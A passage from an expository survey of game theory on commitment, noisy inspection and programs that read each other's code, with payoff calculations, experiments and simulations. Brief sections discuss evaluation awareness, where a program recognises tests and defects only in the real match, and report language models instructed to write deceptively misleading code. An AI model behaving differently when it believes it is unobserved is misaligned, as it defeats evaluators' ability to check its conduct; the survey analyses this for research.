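Turocy computed the equilibria at different levels of accuracy and found that this equilibrium exists as long as reports are at least 75 per cent accurate. Another mixed equilibrium, in which the leader rarely expands, exists alongside it. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the positive result to more players. Except in games with exceptional payoffs, small noise always approximately preserves at least one of the outcomes of exact observation, although it may remove others.

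A first mover can lose its advantage even without noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* considers a follower that can see the leader's move exactly but must pay a small cost to look. A follower that already knows what the leader will do has no reason to pay, and in many standard games the leader does no better than if its move were hidden. Allowing for imperfectly rational players restores the value of moving first.

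### What happened in the laboratory

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on 142 students in Berlin. Each student kept the same role and met a new opponent in every round. The payoffs, in German marks, differed from Bagwell's but gave the players the same incentives. The table shows how often pairs reached the outcome expected under exact observation and how often the one Bagwell predicted under noise.

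| Error rate | Rounds | Leader expands, follower yields | Leader holds back, follower competes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 69% | 22% |
| 1% | 5 | 74% | 13% |
| 10% | 5 | 47% | 40% |
| 10% | 10 | 61% | 24% |

Only inexperienced players facing 10 per cent errors behaved somewhat as Bagwell predicted. In the first round of the five-round session, 13 of the 20 leaders held back, but in the ten-round session, 9 of the 11 leaders expanded in each of the last three rounds. With 1 per cent errors, 19 of 20 leaders expanded in round five.

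Bagwell's equilibrium requires followers to ignore their reports and compete. Followers who received a report of expansion competed in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5 per cent), slightly less often than those who had seen the expansion with certainty (10.4 per cent).

By the last round, the leaders' choices were consistent with van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium. The evidence from followers is weaker, because few of them received a report of holding back. Huck and Müller give a simpler explanation, which is that followers mostly believed the report and gave the best reply to it, and leaders learned that they did. Believing the report was sensible, because leaders did not all expand. When 1 per cent of reports were wrong, leaders held back 17 per cent of the time, so a report of holding back was about 95 per cent likely to be true. The argument for ignoring reports applies only to followers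 who are already certain of the leader's move.

### Strangers with a track record

*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2016) studies players who meet only once. Before playing a prisoner's dilemma, each player sees a random sample of k moves that its partner made against others. The sample is an unreliable guide to the partner's character, and players can respond to it however they like.

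A small fraction of the population are committed types, who follow fixed rules whether or not they benefit from doing so. They make a bad record informative, since a partner with many past defections is more likely to defect again. They also undermine the belief-free equilibria that others had proposed for this setting. In those equilibria players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but any difference in what they expect from their partners can make them prefer one to the other.

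The rest of the answer depends on when defection is most tempting. Suppose each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator gets −l. A player then gains g by defecting against a cooperator and l by defecting against a defector.

If g is larger than l, players gain most by defecting against partners who seem likely to cooperate. A player then has less reason to defect against someone with a bad record, so a bad record carries no penalty. Under mild conditions, permanent defection is the only equilibrium that survives, however many past moves players see.

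If l is larger than g, defection is most attractive against a likely defector, so players punish bad records out of self-interest. Cooperation is then stable if players see at least two past moves. They cooperate with partners who show no defections, defect with some intermediate probability against those who show one, and always defect against those who show two or more. If they see only one move, cooperation also requires g to be at most 1.

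In the running example, g and l are both 0.25, which is the boundary between the two cases. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the partner does, so the player has no direct reason to treat a partner differently because of its record. A small change to the payoffs would move the example into one case or the other. If the lone cooperator lost 0.4 more, the result for cooperation would apply, and if the lone defector gained 0.4 more, only defection would survive.

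More informative records can support cooperation even without such a change. Heller and Mohlin also consider players who see whether each of the partner's sampled encounters ended in mutual cooperation or in conflict, but not who caused the conflict. Cooperation is then possible if a lone defector gains less than half of what the victim loses. In the running example, the defector gains 1 and the victim loses 5, so the condition holds.

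### Programs that are bound to respond

A program can act on a report without any belief about whether the report is correct. The identical-program rule defects when the texts differ, whatever the reason. The player who submits such a program weighs its consequences before any report exists, when choosing a different program would still change the probability of a bad report from p to q. Block and Levine's players are bound to their codes of conduct in the same way.

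Binding a program in advance would also settle Bagwell's problem, by making the follower's response credible. Suppose the follower must submit a program that yields after a report of expansion and competes after a report of holding back. If 1 per cent of reports are wrong, the leader gets 4.98 by expanding and 4.02 by holding back, so it expands without randomising. But the follower gets only 1.99, compared with 4 if both players know that its program will always compete. A follower free to choose its program would therefore prefer to bind itself to ignoring the report.

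In a single prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by punishing after a bad report, because defecting raises its own payoff by 1. Defecting after a good report would also raise its payoff by 1, and only the program's commitment prevents it. Each player can nevertheless benefit from being bound to cooperate after a good report.

A program that reasons afresh after reading its report has no such commitment. By then, nothing it does can affect what the other program has read or how that program will respond. Defecting raises its payoff by 1 whether the other program cooperates or defects, so it defects even when its report is good and it is certain that the other will cooperate. A program that reads it competently and cooperates only with cooperators would foresee this and defect against it.

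In games where the best reply depends on the other player's move, a program that reasons afresh can respond to a report of a deviation only if it considered one likely enough beforehand. A follower in Bagwell's game that reasons this way should compete if the leader is more likely than not to have held back. With a 1 per cent error rate, a report that the leader held back is more likely to be true than false if more than one leader in a hundred holds back. If only one in a thousand does, the report is about 91 per cent likely to be false, and the follower should yield.

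## Can noisy code reading support cooperation in a single game?

A player who submits a program commits to it, so the program can punish a bad report whether or not the player believes the report. Whether this is enough for cooperation depends on how often the reports are wrong. Economists have studied this question in self-referential games, where a player's strategy determines how the player responds to a signal about the other player and also influences the signal the other player receives. Programs that read each other fit this description, as do people who blush when they lie, an example from the economist Robert Frank. Their honesty affects both how they act and what others can see.

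### What survives in a population of imitators

In *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, Levine and Pesendorfer (1999) ask which equilibrium of such a game would last. In their model, members of a large population meet in pairs, and one member at a time reconsiders its strategy. That member usually adopts the most successful strategy in use, occasionally copies somebody at random, and very rarely tries a strategy that nobody is using. They assume that one such innovation is less likely than enough random copying to convert the whole population to a single strategy. As a result, everyone uses the same strategy almost all the time.

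A strategy lasts only if it does better than each rival whenever the two share the population and at least half of the population uses the strategy. A rival can then replace it only if random copying converts about half of the population, while the strategy can replace the rival with slightly less copying. Because random copying is rare, even this small difference decides the long-run outcome.

If players recognise their own strategy without error, the winning strategy in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with copies of itself and defects against everyone else. Each player gets 5. But two versions of this strategy that differ in some irrelevant detail don't recognise each other. While one version is replacing the other, their users punish each other, which causes brief bursts of conflict in the population.

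For the noisy case, Levine and Pesendorfer assume that an action a costs the player c(a) and gives the other player b(a). A report y has probability s(y) if the two strategies are the same and d(y) if they differ. They prove that the surviving strategy responds to y with the action that maximises

[s(y) − d(y)]b(a) − [s(y) + d(y)]c(a).

The formula measures how much an action helps a strategy against a rival when each has half of the population. A benefit given to a copy raises the strategy's own average payoff, while a benefit given to a stranger raises the rival's. In both cases, giving the benefit lowers the giver's own payoff. Players therefore respond to reports as if half of the population were strangers, even when everyone uses the same strategy, and so they punish one another after false alarms.

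In the running example, cooperating costs 1 and gives 5. A bad report always leads to defection. A good report has probability 1 − p from a copy and 1 − q from a stranger, so the surviving strategy cooperates after it if 5(q − p) > 2 − p − q, or

q > 1/3 + 2p/3.

With a false alarm rate of 0.1, cooperation requires a detection rate above 0.4. Below that, everyone ends up defecting, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

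The outcome can also be worse than mutual defection. Levine and Pesendorfer give an example with a cooperative action, a neutral one and a hostile one that hurts both players. For some levels of accuracy, the surviving strategy is neutral after a good report and hostile after a bad one. The same happens in the running example with p = 0.1 and q = 0.35 if players can also give up 1 to take 5 away from the other player. A good report is then only 1.4 times as likely from a copy as from a stranger, which is too weak to justify cooperation, but a bad report is 3.5 times as likely from a stranger as from a copy, which is strong enough to justify an attack. When everyone follows this strategy, each player attacks in 10 per cent of encounters and averages 0.4, compared with 1 from mutual defection. A player who stopped attacking would be using a different strategy, so others would attack it 35 per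 cent of the time and it would average −0.75.

The published version, *The evolution of cooperation through imitation* (2007), reports that long-run outcomes become more efficient as information becomes more accurate. Duclaux and colleagues found a similar pattern in their coarse-inspection experiments with the prisoner's dilemma. Greater transparency increased both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much emerged when successful programs spread.

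### One prisoner's dilemma with noisy reports

Block and Levine simplify the question by asking only whether cooperation is an equilibrium. They consider a code of conduct in which players cooperate after a good report and defect after a bad one.

If both players adopt it, each cooperates with probability 1 − p. A player then spends 1 − p on cooperating and receives 5(1 − p) from the other player, for a payoff of

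1 − (1 − p) + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

Now suppose that one player chooses to defect whatever the report. The other still cooperates with probability 1 − q, so the defector gets 1 + 5(1 − q), or 6 − 5q. No other deviation does better, because the other player's report depends only on whether the codes differ, and once they do, defecting always pays more. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

q ≥ 1/5 + 4p/5.

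Without false alarms, detecting one deviation in five is enough. The detection rate, q, must be at least 28 per cent if the false-alarm rate, p, is 10 per cent, and at least 60 per cent if p is 50 per cent. These requirements are lower than Levine and Pesendorfer's. If p is 10 per cent and q is 35 per cent, players who already share the code have no reason to abandon it, but in a population of imitators defection would eventually replace it.

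In the repeated game, trigger strategies can support cooperation between patient players if the likelihood ratio q/p is above 1.25, but no ratio is enough by itself in the single game. The signal with p = 0.01 and q = 0.05 has a ratio of 5 and supports a payoff of 4.75 in the repeated game. In the single game, a defector would get 5.75 with this signal and a conforming player only 4.96, because most defectors escape detection and the rest can lose at most 5.

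### How much to forgive in a single game

The code in this example punishes every bad report. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, each player gets 4.6 and a defector gets only 3.5, so the punishment is far more than is needed to deter defection. Block and Levine's general theorem uses a random device to punish only some bad reports, and their one-shot example can be modified to do the same.

Let a program defect after a bad report with probability φ and otherwise forgive it. Conforming players then defect with probability pφ, so each gets 5 − 4pφ. A constant defector faces punishment with probability qφ and gets 6 − 5qφ. Deterrence requires 5 − 4pφ ≥ 6 − 5qφ, or

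φ ≥ 1/(5q − 4p).

Conforming players do best with the smallest φ that satisfies this condition. For p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the smallest φ is about 0.48, and each player gets about 4.81. Forgiving just over half of the bad reports recovers about half of the payoff lost to false alarms. If reading is perfect, the smallest φ is 0.2, so programs can forgive 80 per cent of bad reports, the same share that generous tit-for-tat forgives when errors are rare and players are very patient.

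At exactly this level of forgiveness, conforming and defecting give the same payoff. Unlike the private-monitoring equilibria that depend on indifference, this equilibrium still holds if punishment increases slightly. With φ = 0.5, a conforming player gets 4.80 and a defector gets 4.75, so players strictly prefer to submit the agreed program.

Players who are unsure how accurate their reports are should forgive somewhat less than the formula allows, because punishing too rarely gives them a reason to defect, while punishing too often lowers their payoffs only slightly. If they raise φ to 0.6, each gets 4.76, and the code still deters defection even if q is only 0.42.

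### The same signals in the repeated game

With the smallest deterring φ, the single-game payoff is

5 − 4p/(5q − 4p) = 5 − 4/(5q/p − 4).

The loss depends only on the likelihood ratio. The same is true for the best symmetric trigger strategy, which gives 5 − 1/(q/p − 1). The table compares the two, and its last column also gives the lowest discount factor at which the trigger strategy works.

| p | q | Bad reports punished in the single game | Single game, all bad reports punished | Single game, best forgiveness | Repeated game, best trigger strategy |
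|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 (δ ≥ 0.20) |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 22% | 4.80 | 4.96 | 4.94 (δ ≥ 0.22) |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 48% | 4.60 | 4.81 | 4.75 (δ ≥ 0.40) |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 42% | 3.40 | 4.33 | 4.00 (δ ≥ 0.45) |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 74% | 2.60 | 3.22 | 1.00 (no gain) |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | Cannot deter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.75 (δ ≥ 0.87) |

Neither loss disappears as long as the likelihood ratio stays the same. If p and q both double, players can punish half as large a share of bad reports, but conforming players receive twice as many, so they face as much punishment as before. Greater patience doesn't reduce either loss, since the trigger strategy's payoff doesn't depend on δ and the single game has no future. To reduce the loss, players need reports that distinguish conforming programs from deviating ones more sharply. In the repeated game, they can also use separate reports to transfer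 payoff between players.

Where the single game can support cooperation at all, it loses less than the trigger strategy does. Generous tit-for-tat helps to explain why, because it gives the same 4.75 as the trigger strategy but punishes as the programs here do, by withholding cooperation from one player. In a repeated game, a player has to defect to punish, and this may cause the other player to receive a bad report and punish in turn. With p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and very patient players, half of the bad reports lead to punishment. If nobody reacted to the punishments themselves, players would defect in 5 per cent of rounds and average 4.80. Because they do react, they defect in 6.25 per cent of rounds and average 4.75. In a program game, the report is about the program, not its move, so a program that punishes as agreed doesn't provoke further punishment.

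The remaining 0.01 is due to a smaller gain from deviating. A conforming program already defects after some false alarms, so switching to constant defection saves the cost of cooperating slightly less often than it would if conforming programs always cooperated.

The bottom two rows of the table show opposite cases. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.75, reports are wrong so often that a trigger strategy gains nothing, but the single game still supports a payoff of 3.22. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.05, accusations are so rare that only a long future makes the penalty large enough to compensate.

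### Shared and independent reports

When players get private reports in a repeated game, it matters a great deal whether one player's report says anything about the other's. In this single game, it makes no difference to average payoffs. Block and Levine assume independent reports. With p = 0.1 and every bad report punished, both players cooperate 81 per cent of the time, one defects alone 18 per cent of the time, and both defect 1 per cent of the time. A player's average is

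0.81 × 5 + 0.09 × 6 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.6.

If both programs received the same report instead, they would both cooperate 90 per cent of the time and both defect the other 10 per cent. The average payoff would still be 4.6 (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1). Sharing the report only removes the outcomes in which one player gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

The averages match because each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* calls such games additively decomposable. The averages therefore depend only on each player's overall chance of cooperating, which a correlation between the reports doesn't change. A deviating program also gains nothing from seeing the other's report, since defecting raises its payoff by 1 in every case.

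This equality does not hold with other payoffs. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, conforming players average 2.89 with independent reports and 2.80 with a shared one. The players' combined payoff is 5 when only one defects, which is more than 4, the average of the combined payoffs from mutual cooperation (6) and mutual defection (2). False alarms therefore do less harm when they occur separately for each player. Cooperation requires a detection rate of about 53 per cent with independent reports and 55 per cent with a shared one.

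### When some deviations are easier to detect

So far, any code that differs from the agreed one has had the same chance q of causing a bad report, but real inspections seldom work like this. Block and Levine suggest that a program unable to compare two texts in full could compare a random sample of lines. Identical programs always pass this test, so p is 0, but the detection rate depends on how many lines differ. In their short example program, changing one line is enough to turn cooperation into defection, and the test catches the change only if the sample includes that line. Since q must be at least 1/5, the programs have to sample at least a fifth of each other's lines. If a defector had to change two lines, sampling about 11 per cent would be enough.

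More generally, defecting raises a program's payoff by 1, and the other program's defection lowers it by 5. A program therefore gains nothing by deviating if every increase in its own chance of defecting raises the other program's chance of defecting by at least a fifth as much. A small deviation can be hard to detect without undermining cooperation, as long as it gains little.

The threshold programs described earlier, each of which cooperates if the distance between the two thresholds plus a random error is no higher than its own threshold, satisfy this condition easily. If both thresholds are 1 and one player lowers its own to 0.9, the other program defects 10 per cent of the time. The deviator's program defects 20 per cent of the time, because it compares the same distance with a lower threshold. The deviator saves 0.2 and loses 0.5. To defect all the time, it would have to lower its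 threshold to 0.5. The other program would then defect half the time, so the deviator would save 1 and lose 2.5.

In this model, players can still cooperate fully when the range of the error widens, because they can raise their thresholds to match. The shape of the error's distribution matters more. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* considers a game in which cooperation gives the other player only 2 and the error has a single most likely value. In that game, players can sustain a common threshold only if it is no higher than that value. If the error is normally distributed, programs that follow such a threshold cooperate at most half the time.

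Cooperation is limited because players may gain by secretly setting a stricter threshold. When the threshold lies above the most likely error, lowering it makes the deviator's defections rise more than twice as fast as the other program's, so a benefit of 2 is too small to deter this. A benefit of 5 allows much more cooperation. In the running example, the same threshold programs with normal errors can cooperate about 99 per cent of the time in equilibrium.

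The agreement fails if inspection has a low detection rate for even one profitable deviation, however well it detects others. Levine and Pesendorfer find that adding a strategy nobody can distinguish from any other eliminates cooperation.

### Agreeing on what counts as the same

The model also assumes that both players adopt the same code. A code of conduct states what every player should do, so players in different roles can still compare codes. But they have to compare the text, because no program can decide in general whether two differently written programs do the same thing (Block 2014, *Essays on Self-Referential Games*).

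Forgiveness protects players against failures to coordinate on the same code as well as against false alarms. Suppose that two players intend to use the best forgiving code for p = 0.1 and q = 0.5 but write it differently. Each program gets a bad report half the time and punishes 48 per cent of those reports. The players average 4.05, compared with 4.81 if their code were identical and 3 if their differing programs never forgave. Forgiveness helps even more under exact reading, where the two versions would always defect against each other without it but would average 4.2 if they forgave 80 per cent of bad reports.

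Programs can tolerate differences between them in other ways. If one threshold program uses 1 and the other uses 0.95, the first cooperates 95 per cent of the time and gets a payoff of 4.55, while the second cooperates 90 per cent of the time and gets 4.85. Duclaux and colleagues study DupocBot, which cooperates if it can prove within a set length that its opponent will cooperate, so the two programs' text can differ.

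A game can also have more than one equilibrium, so the existence of a cooperative one doesn't determine which code players will choose. In Block and Levine's model, codes that always defect remain an equilibrium however accurate the reports are. In the threshold game, any common threshold above 0 and up to 1 is a cooperative equilibrium. At a threshold of 0.5, both programs cooperate half the time and each player gets 3.

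*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* shows that, in symmetric games with additive payoffs, only one equilibrium outcome is Pareto-optimal if the measure of difference meets certain conditions, including that copies look at least as similar as any other pair. Pareto-optimal here means that no other equilibrium makes one player better off without hurting the other. This outcome gives both players the same payoff, which rules out the unequal bargains that exact code reading allows, but players still have to find an equilibrium that produces it.

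In the same paper's machine-learning experiments, pairs of policies that started at random and took turns learning a best response generally ended in mutual defection. The researchers then trained policies in advance to cooperate with copies of themselves and to respond optimally to randomly generated policies. Pairs that started with this training found equilibria with partial cooperation.

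## What must an inspection be able to detect?

Even one profitable deviation that an inspection misses is enough to undermine cooperation in a single game, because a player who wants to cheat will choose it. An inspection can therefore be worthless even if its average detection rate is high.

### Deviations that leave no trace

The coarse-inspection model of Duclaux and colleagues, in which each program acts on a belief that depends only on the opponent's actual program, shows this most clearly. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always change what its program does without changing what the other program is told. More exactly, take any program π that the player might submit, any belief μ that its program might receive, and any move x. There must then be an available program ρ that

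- gives the opponent's program the same belief as π does, and
- plays x when it receives μ.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria produce only the pure equilibrium outcomes of the ordinary game. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and play a₁ and a₂, and let x be a best reply to a₂ for player 1. Player 1 could submit a program that plays x but gives player 2's program the same belief as before, so player 2's program would still play a₂. Since the original programs were in equilibrium, this switch can't raise player 1's payoff, so a₁ was already a best reply to a₂. The same argument applies to player 2, so (a₁, a₂) is an equilibrium of the ordinary game. Conversely, players can reproduce any pure equilibrium of the ordinary game by submitting programs that ignore their input.

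In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. This holds even if only one player's deviations are undetectable. That player must defect in any pure equilibrium, so the other player would get 0 by cooperating but can guarantee itself 1 with a program that always defects.

A player can have undetectable deviations only if every program shares its report with at least one other, since one program must be able to cooperate where another with the same report defects. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an inspection that gives even one program a unique report, but this isn't enough to make cooperation possible. In the running example, two programs can cooperate in equilibrium only if each responds by defecting to the report of any program that would defect against it.

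### Moves leave traces, but programs need not

The rank conditions for repeated games also depend on whether a change in behaviour changes the signal. Individual full rank fails when a player can replace one move with others without changing the signal probabilities. Undetectable deviations are the same failure in a setting without chance.

Repeated games and code inspection differ in where the evidence comes from. In a repeated game, a player gains from defecting only by actually defecting, and that same move generates the signal. A plan to defect in a situation that never arises doesn't affect the signal, but it also gains the player nothing. A program is inspected before the match, and the inspection may cover only situations other than the match itself. The program can then cooperate in every situation inspected and still defect in the match.

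Duclaux and colleagues give the example of black-box testing, in which a player sees only how the other program behaves on a set of test inputs. The program can then deviate on every other input without being detected. Tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from the real interaction. The paper connects this with evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise that they are being tested.

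The running example shows how closely a test must resemble the real match. Suppose that each program runs one test on the other and defects if the other defects in the test. A deviating program tries to recognise the real match and defects only when it classifies a match as real. If it recognises the real match with probability h and mistakes a test for the real match with probability f, it gains h and loses 5f on average. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if f is at least a fifth of h. For example, a program that recognises the real match 90 per cent of the time gains nothing overall by cheating if it mistakes at least 18 per cent of tests for the real match.

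### A simulation with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma with eight programs to see what happens between no information and exact reading. Two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

| Program | When it cooperates |
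|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| TitForTatBot | If the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | If the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
| DupocBot | If it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it |
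| CupodBot | Unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects against it |

When the programs can identify each other exactly, some equilibria are fully cooperative, in one both players cooperate 61 per cent of the time, and in others both defect. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DupocBot at least a ninth of the time. The researchers also drew 1,000 random starting populations and let programs that earned more than average become more common. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation.

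They then blurred the programs' information. Each program receives a belief that gives the most weight to the actual opponent and less weight to other programs the more they differ from it. It adds up the probabilities of all the opponents it would cooperate with and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. The researchers measured the difference between programs in two ways. The behavioural measure counts the opponents in the library against which two programs act differently, and the syntactic measure counts the edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger one.

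A transparency level is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the belief would remove. Eight equally likely programs give three bits of uncertainty, so a signal at level 0.5 would remove 1.5 bits. The simulations covered 101 transparency levels, from 0 to 1, and nine levels of caution. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium, for caution levels of 0.5 and above.

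| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of behavioural transparency where they cycle and cooperate about 20 per cent of the time. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but populations above the threshold don't settle on it.

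The first threshold in the table follows from how the programs treat each other. DupocBot cooperates with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and copies of itself. At a transparency of just under 0.14, a DupocBot facing a copy of itself assigns a probability of 31 per cent to DupocBot, 14 per cent to TitForTatBot and 5 per cent to CooperateBot. These add up to 50 per cent, which is just enough for cooperation at a caution of 0.5. Two copies can therefore cooperate even though each assigns a probability of less than half to facing another copy, because the decision depends on the total probability of facing a program that would cooperate.

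These thresholds depend on the choice of programs. Nobody in the simulation could write a new program to exploit the blur, and the library lacks the obvious candidate, a near-copy of DupocBot that defects only against DupocBot. That program would look almost the same as the original, whereas the programs in the library closest to DupocBot act differently from it against two of the eight opponents. Adding two programs that each cooperate with everyone except one named target slightly reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation, to 97.5 per cent, even with exact identification.

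The thresholds also depend on an unsolved problem in logic. When DupocBot meets DBot or EBot, its move depends on whether it can find a proof of limited length that a certain search will fail, and nobody knows whether such short proofs exist. The table assumes they don't. If they do, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in separate ranges at low transparency, so those levels no longer have a single threshold.

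### Coarse and noisy inspection

The inspection in these simulations is coarse but not noisy. At every transparency level above 0, the eight beliefs all differ, so a program that knew how they were generated could identify its opponent exactly. The simulated programs can't do this because they reduce the belief to a single total and compare it with their caution level, and many opponents' totals fall on the same side of that level. Much of the coarseness therefore comes from how the programs use their information. Undetectable deviations can't explain why cooperation fails at low transparency here, because each program produces a different belief.

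With noisy inspection, a player risks detection whichever deviating program it submits, and the agreed program can make up for a modest detection rate by punishing more of the bad reports it receives. With coarse inspection, a player who knows what the inspection covers can deviate without risk. Harsher punishment doesn't help, because the deviation never causes a bad report.

Adding randomness to a coarse inspection can therefore improve it. Suppose that a program might face any of 20 situations and that the other player can test only four. If the four are always the same, a player can submit a program that defects only in the other 16 and is never caught. If the inspection draws four situations at random after both players have submitted their programs, it catches a defection in any one situation with probability 4/20, or 20 per cent. Without false alarms, this is the lowest detection rate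 that deters defection in the running example, and a fifth test would give players a strict reason to cooperate. Block and Levine's suggestion of comparing a random sample of lines works in the same way. Testing a program's behaviour works only if the program cannot detect that it is being tested.

### One number for similarity

The threshold programs of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* respond to a single noisy number, the distance between the two thresholds plus a random error. When the errors are independent and uniform, and the benefit of cooperation is at least 2, the programs can cooperate in equilibrium only if both players choose the same threshold.

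The thresholds must match because a player can lose by setting its threshold too high as well as too low. Suppose that the error lies between 0 and 1 and both players choose a threshold of 0.5, so that each cooperates half the time and gets 3 in the running example. If player 2 raises its threshold to 0.75, both programs measure a larger difference. Player 2's program also tolerates a larger difference, so it still cooperates half the time, but player 1's program now cooperates only a quarter of the time. Player 2's payoff falls to 1.75 and player 1's rises to 3.25.

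One number is enough here because no player can defect more often without changing it. It need not describe what the other program does, as long as profitable deviations change it enough. A badly chosen measure can also support unequal outcomes, in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only some of the time. The paper's uniqueness theorem rules these out if copies look most alike, the measure treats the players symmetrically, and a program can play any strategy while looking as different as possible. The idea behind the proof is that a player who earned less than the other could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program.

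The paper's machine-learning experiments test whether neural networks can find such equilibria. A network cooperates by producing outputs close to one target function and defects by producing outputs close to another. Each network also receives a noisy measure of how far apart the two networks' outputs are on random inputs. The experiments use a benefit of 5, and adding 6 to every payoff gives the payoffs of the running example.

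Networks without advance training averaged a payoff of 0.74 over 26 runs, slightly below the value of mutual defection. Of 28 pairs whose networks had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, 26 reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was 3.23. The two players' payoffs differed by only about 0.04 on average, in line with the uniqueness theorem. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage of training, then unlearned some of that cooperation when they trained against each other.

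### How well do language models read programs?

Programs that try to analyse each other's code have a poor record. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which entrants received each other's source code. The analysis failed so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored the opponent's code and played at random. Language models offer a more flexible way to read programs, but they can still misread them.

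Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how often language models misread code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and ran the strategies to check the answers. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when comments and program names had been removed, and 84 per cent when every name in the code had been replaced with a meaningless string. Across the models, accuracy was significantly lower for the 85 strategies that use randomness than for the 154 that don't. Reasoning step by step helped weaker models considerably. Mistral Small's accuracy, for example, rose from 40 to 80 per cent on the original code.

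The reader in the experiment was 88 per cent accurate. If its errors were equally common in both directions, p would be 0.12 and q would be 0.88. Programs in the running example could then cooperate while forgiving about three quarters of bad reports, and each player would get 4.88. But the experiment doesn't report the two error rates separately, and its strategies were not written to fool the reader. A model that misreads a particular program may well misread it again, in which case the error is more like a blind spot than noise. A cheating player would look for programs in that blind spot, so cooperation depends on how accurately the reader judges the programs it finds hardest. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but a better average wouldn't by itself show that they read the hardest programs accurately enough.

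In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other over ten stages. Each stage was a ten-round game, either the prisoner's dilemma or a game of collecting coins on a grid. Before writing a new program, the model could read the one its opponent had used in the previous stage. The programs could also read each other while running, but they did so mostly in the first stage. After that, the models mainly read the old code themselves and adapted their next program to it. Only about 10 per cent of later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one. Unlike inspection in the single program game, reading old code can miss a change, because the opponent can replace its program before the next match.

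Some models were told to deceive, including through how their code looked. According to GPT-4o's classification of the programs, only these models regularly wrote misleading ones, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. In simulated populations playing the prisoner's dilemma, both cooperative and deceptive types could take over and remain stable. In the coin game, models told only to maximise their payoff displaced both.

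A language model can also use its reading of an opponent's code to write a program in response. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call language models "approximate interpreters" of an opponent's code, since no method can determine the behaviour of every possible program. In their method, a model writes a program, then revises it using the payoffs it earns and tests of whether it runs. This solved several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food on a grid. Playing the game also exposes misreadings that lower the payoff, a check that isn't available to players who meet only once. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes a similar method in which the model may receive a model-written summary of the opponents' programs instead of the code. A summary has less detail than the code, so it can omit the one line that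 makes a program defect, and the model then can't respond to that line.

### Strategies written in plain language

Glass replaces code with short texts in ordinary language, one for each player's strategy. In this game, one player can share a sum equally or keep all of it. A language model reads both texts and decides what the first player's strategy implies. The nine strategies include "always share", "share only with those who would share with me" and "treat others as they would treat someone who always shares".

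Three models judged all 81 pairings. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 79 and with Claude Fable 5 on 78, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 agreed with each other on about 76. All the disagreements were in the same five pairings, which involved borderline questions, such as whether a strategy that responds to others in some way counts as reciprocal. The errors are also unevenly distributed, since there is little risk of misreading a clearly written strategy but a considerable risk of misreading an ambiguous one.

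That gives players a reason to write clearly. With a sum of 60 and the payoff scale that Glass uses, a player loses about five times as much when another player misreads it and withholds a share as when it wrongly shares with someone. The ratio is almost the same as in the running example, where the other player's cooperation raises a player's payoff by 5 and the player's own cooperation lowers it by 1.

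Some texts don't determine an answer. If two players would each share only with someone who would share with them, the texts are consistent with both players sharing and with both keeping. The models chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge and not to the strategies. Another judge might read the same texts correctly and choose differently.

### Cooperating because of a score

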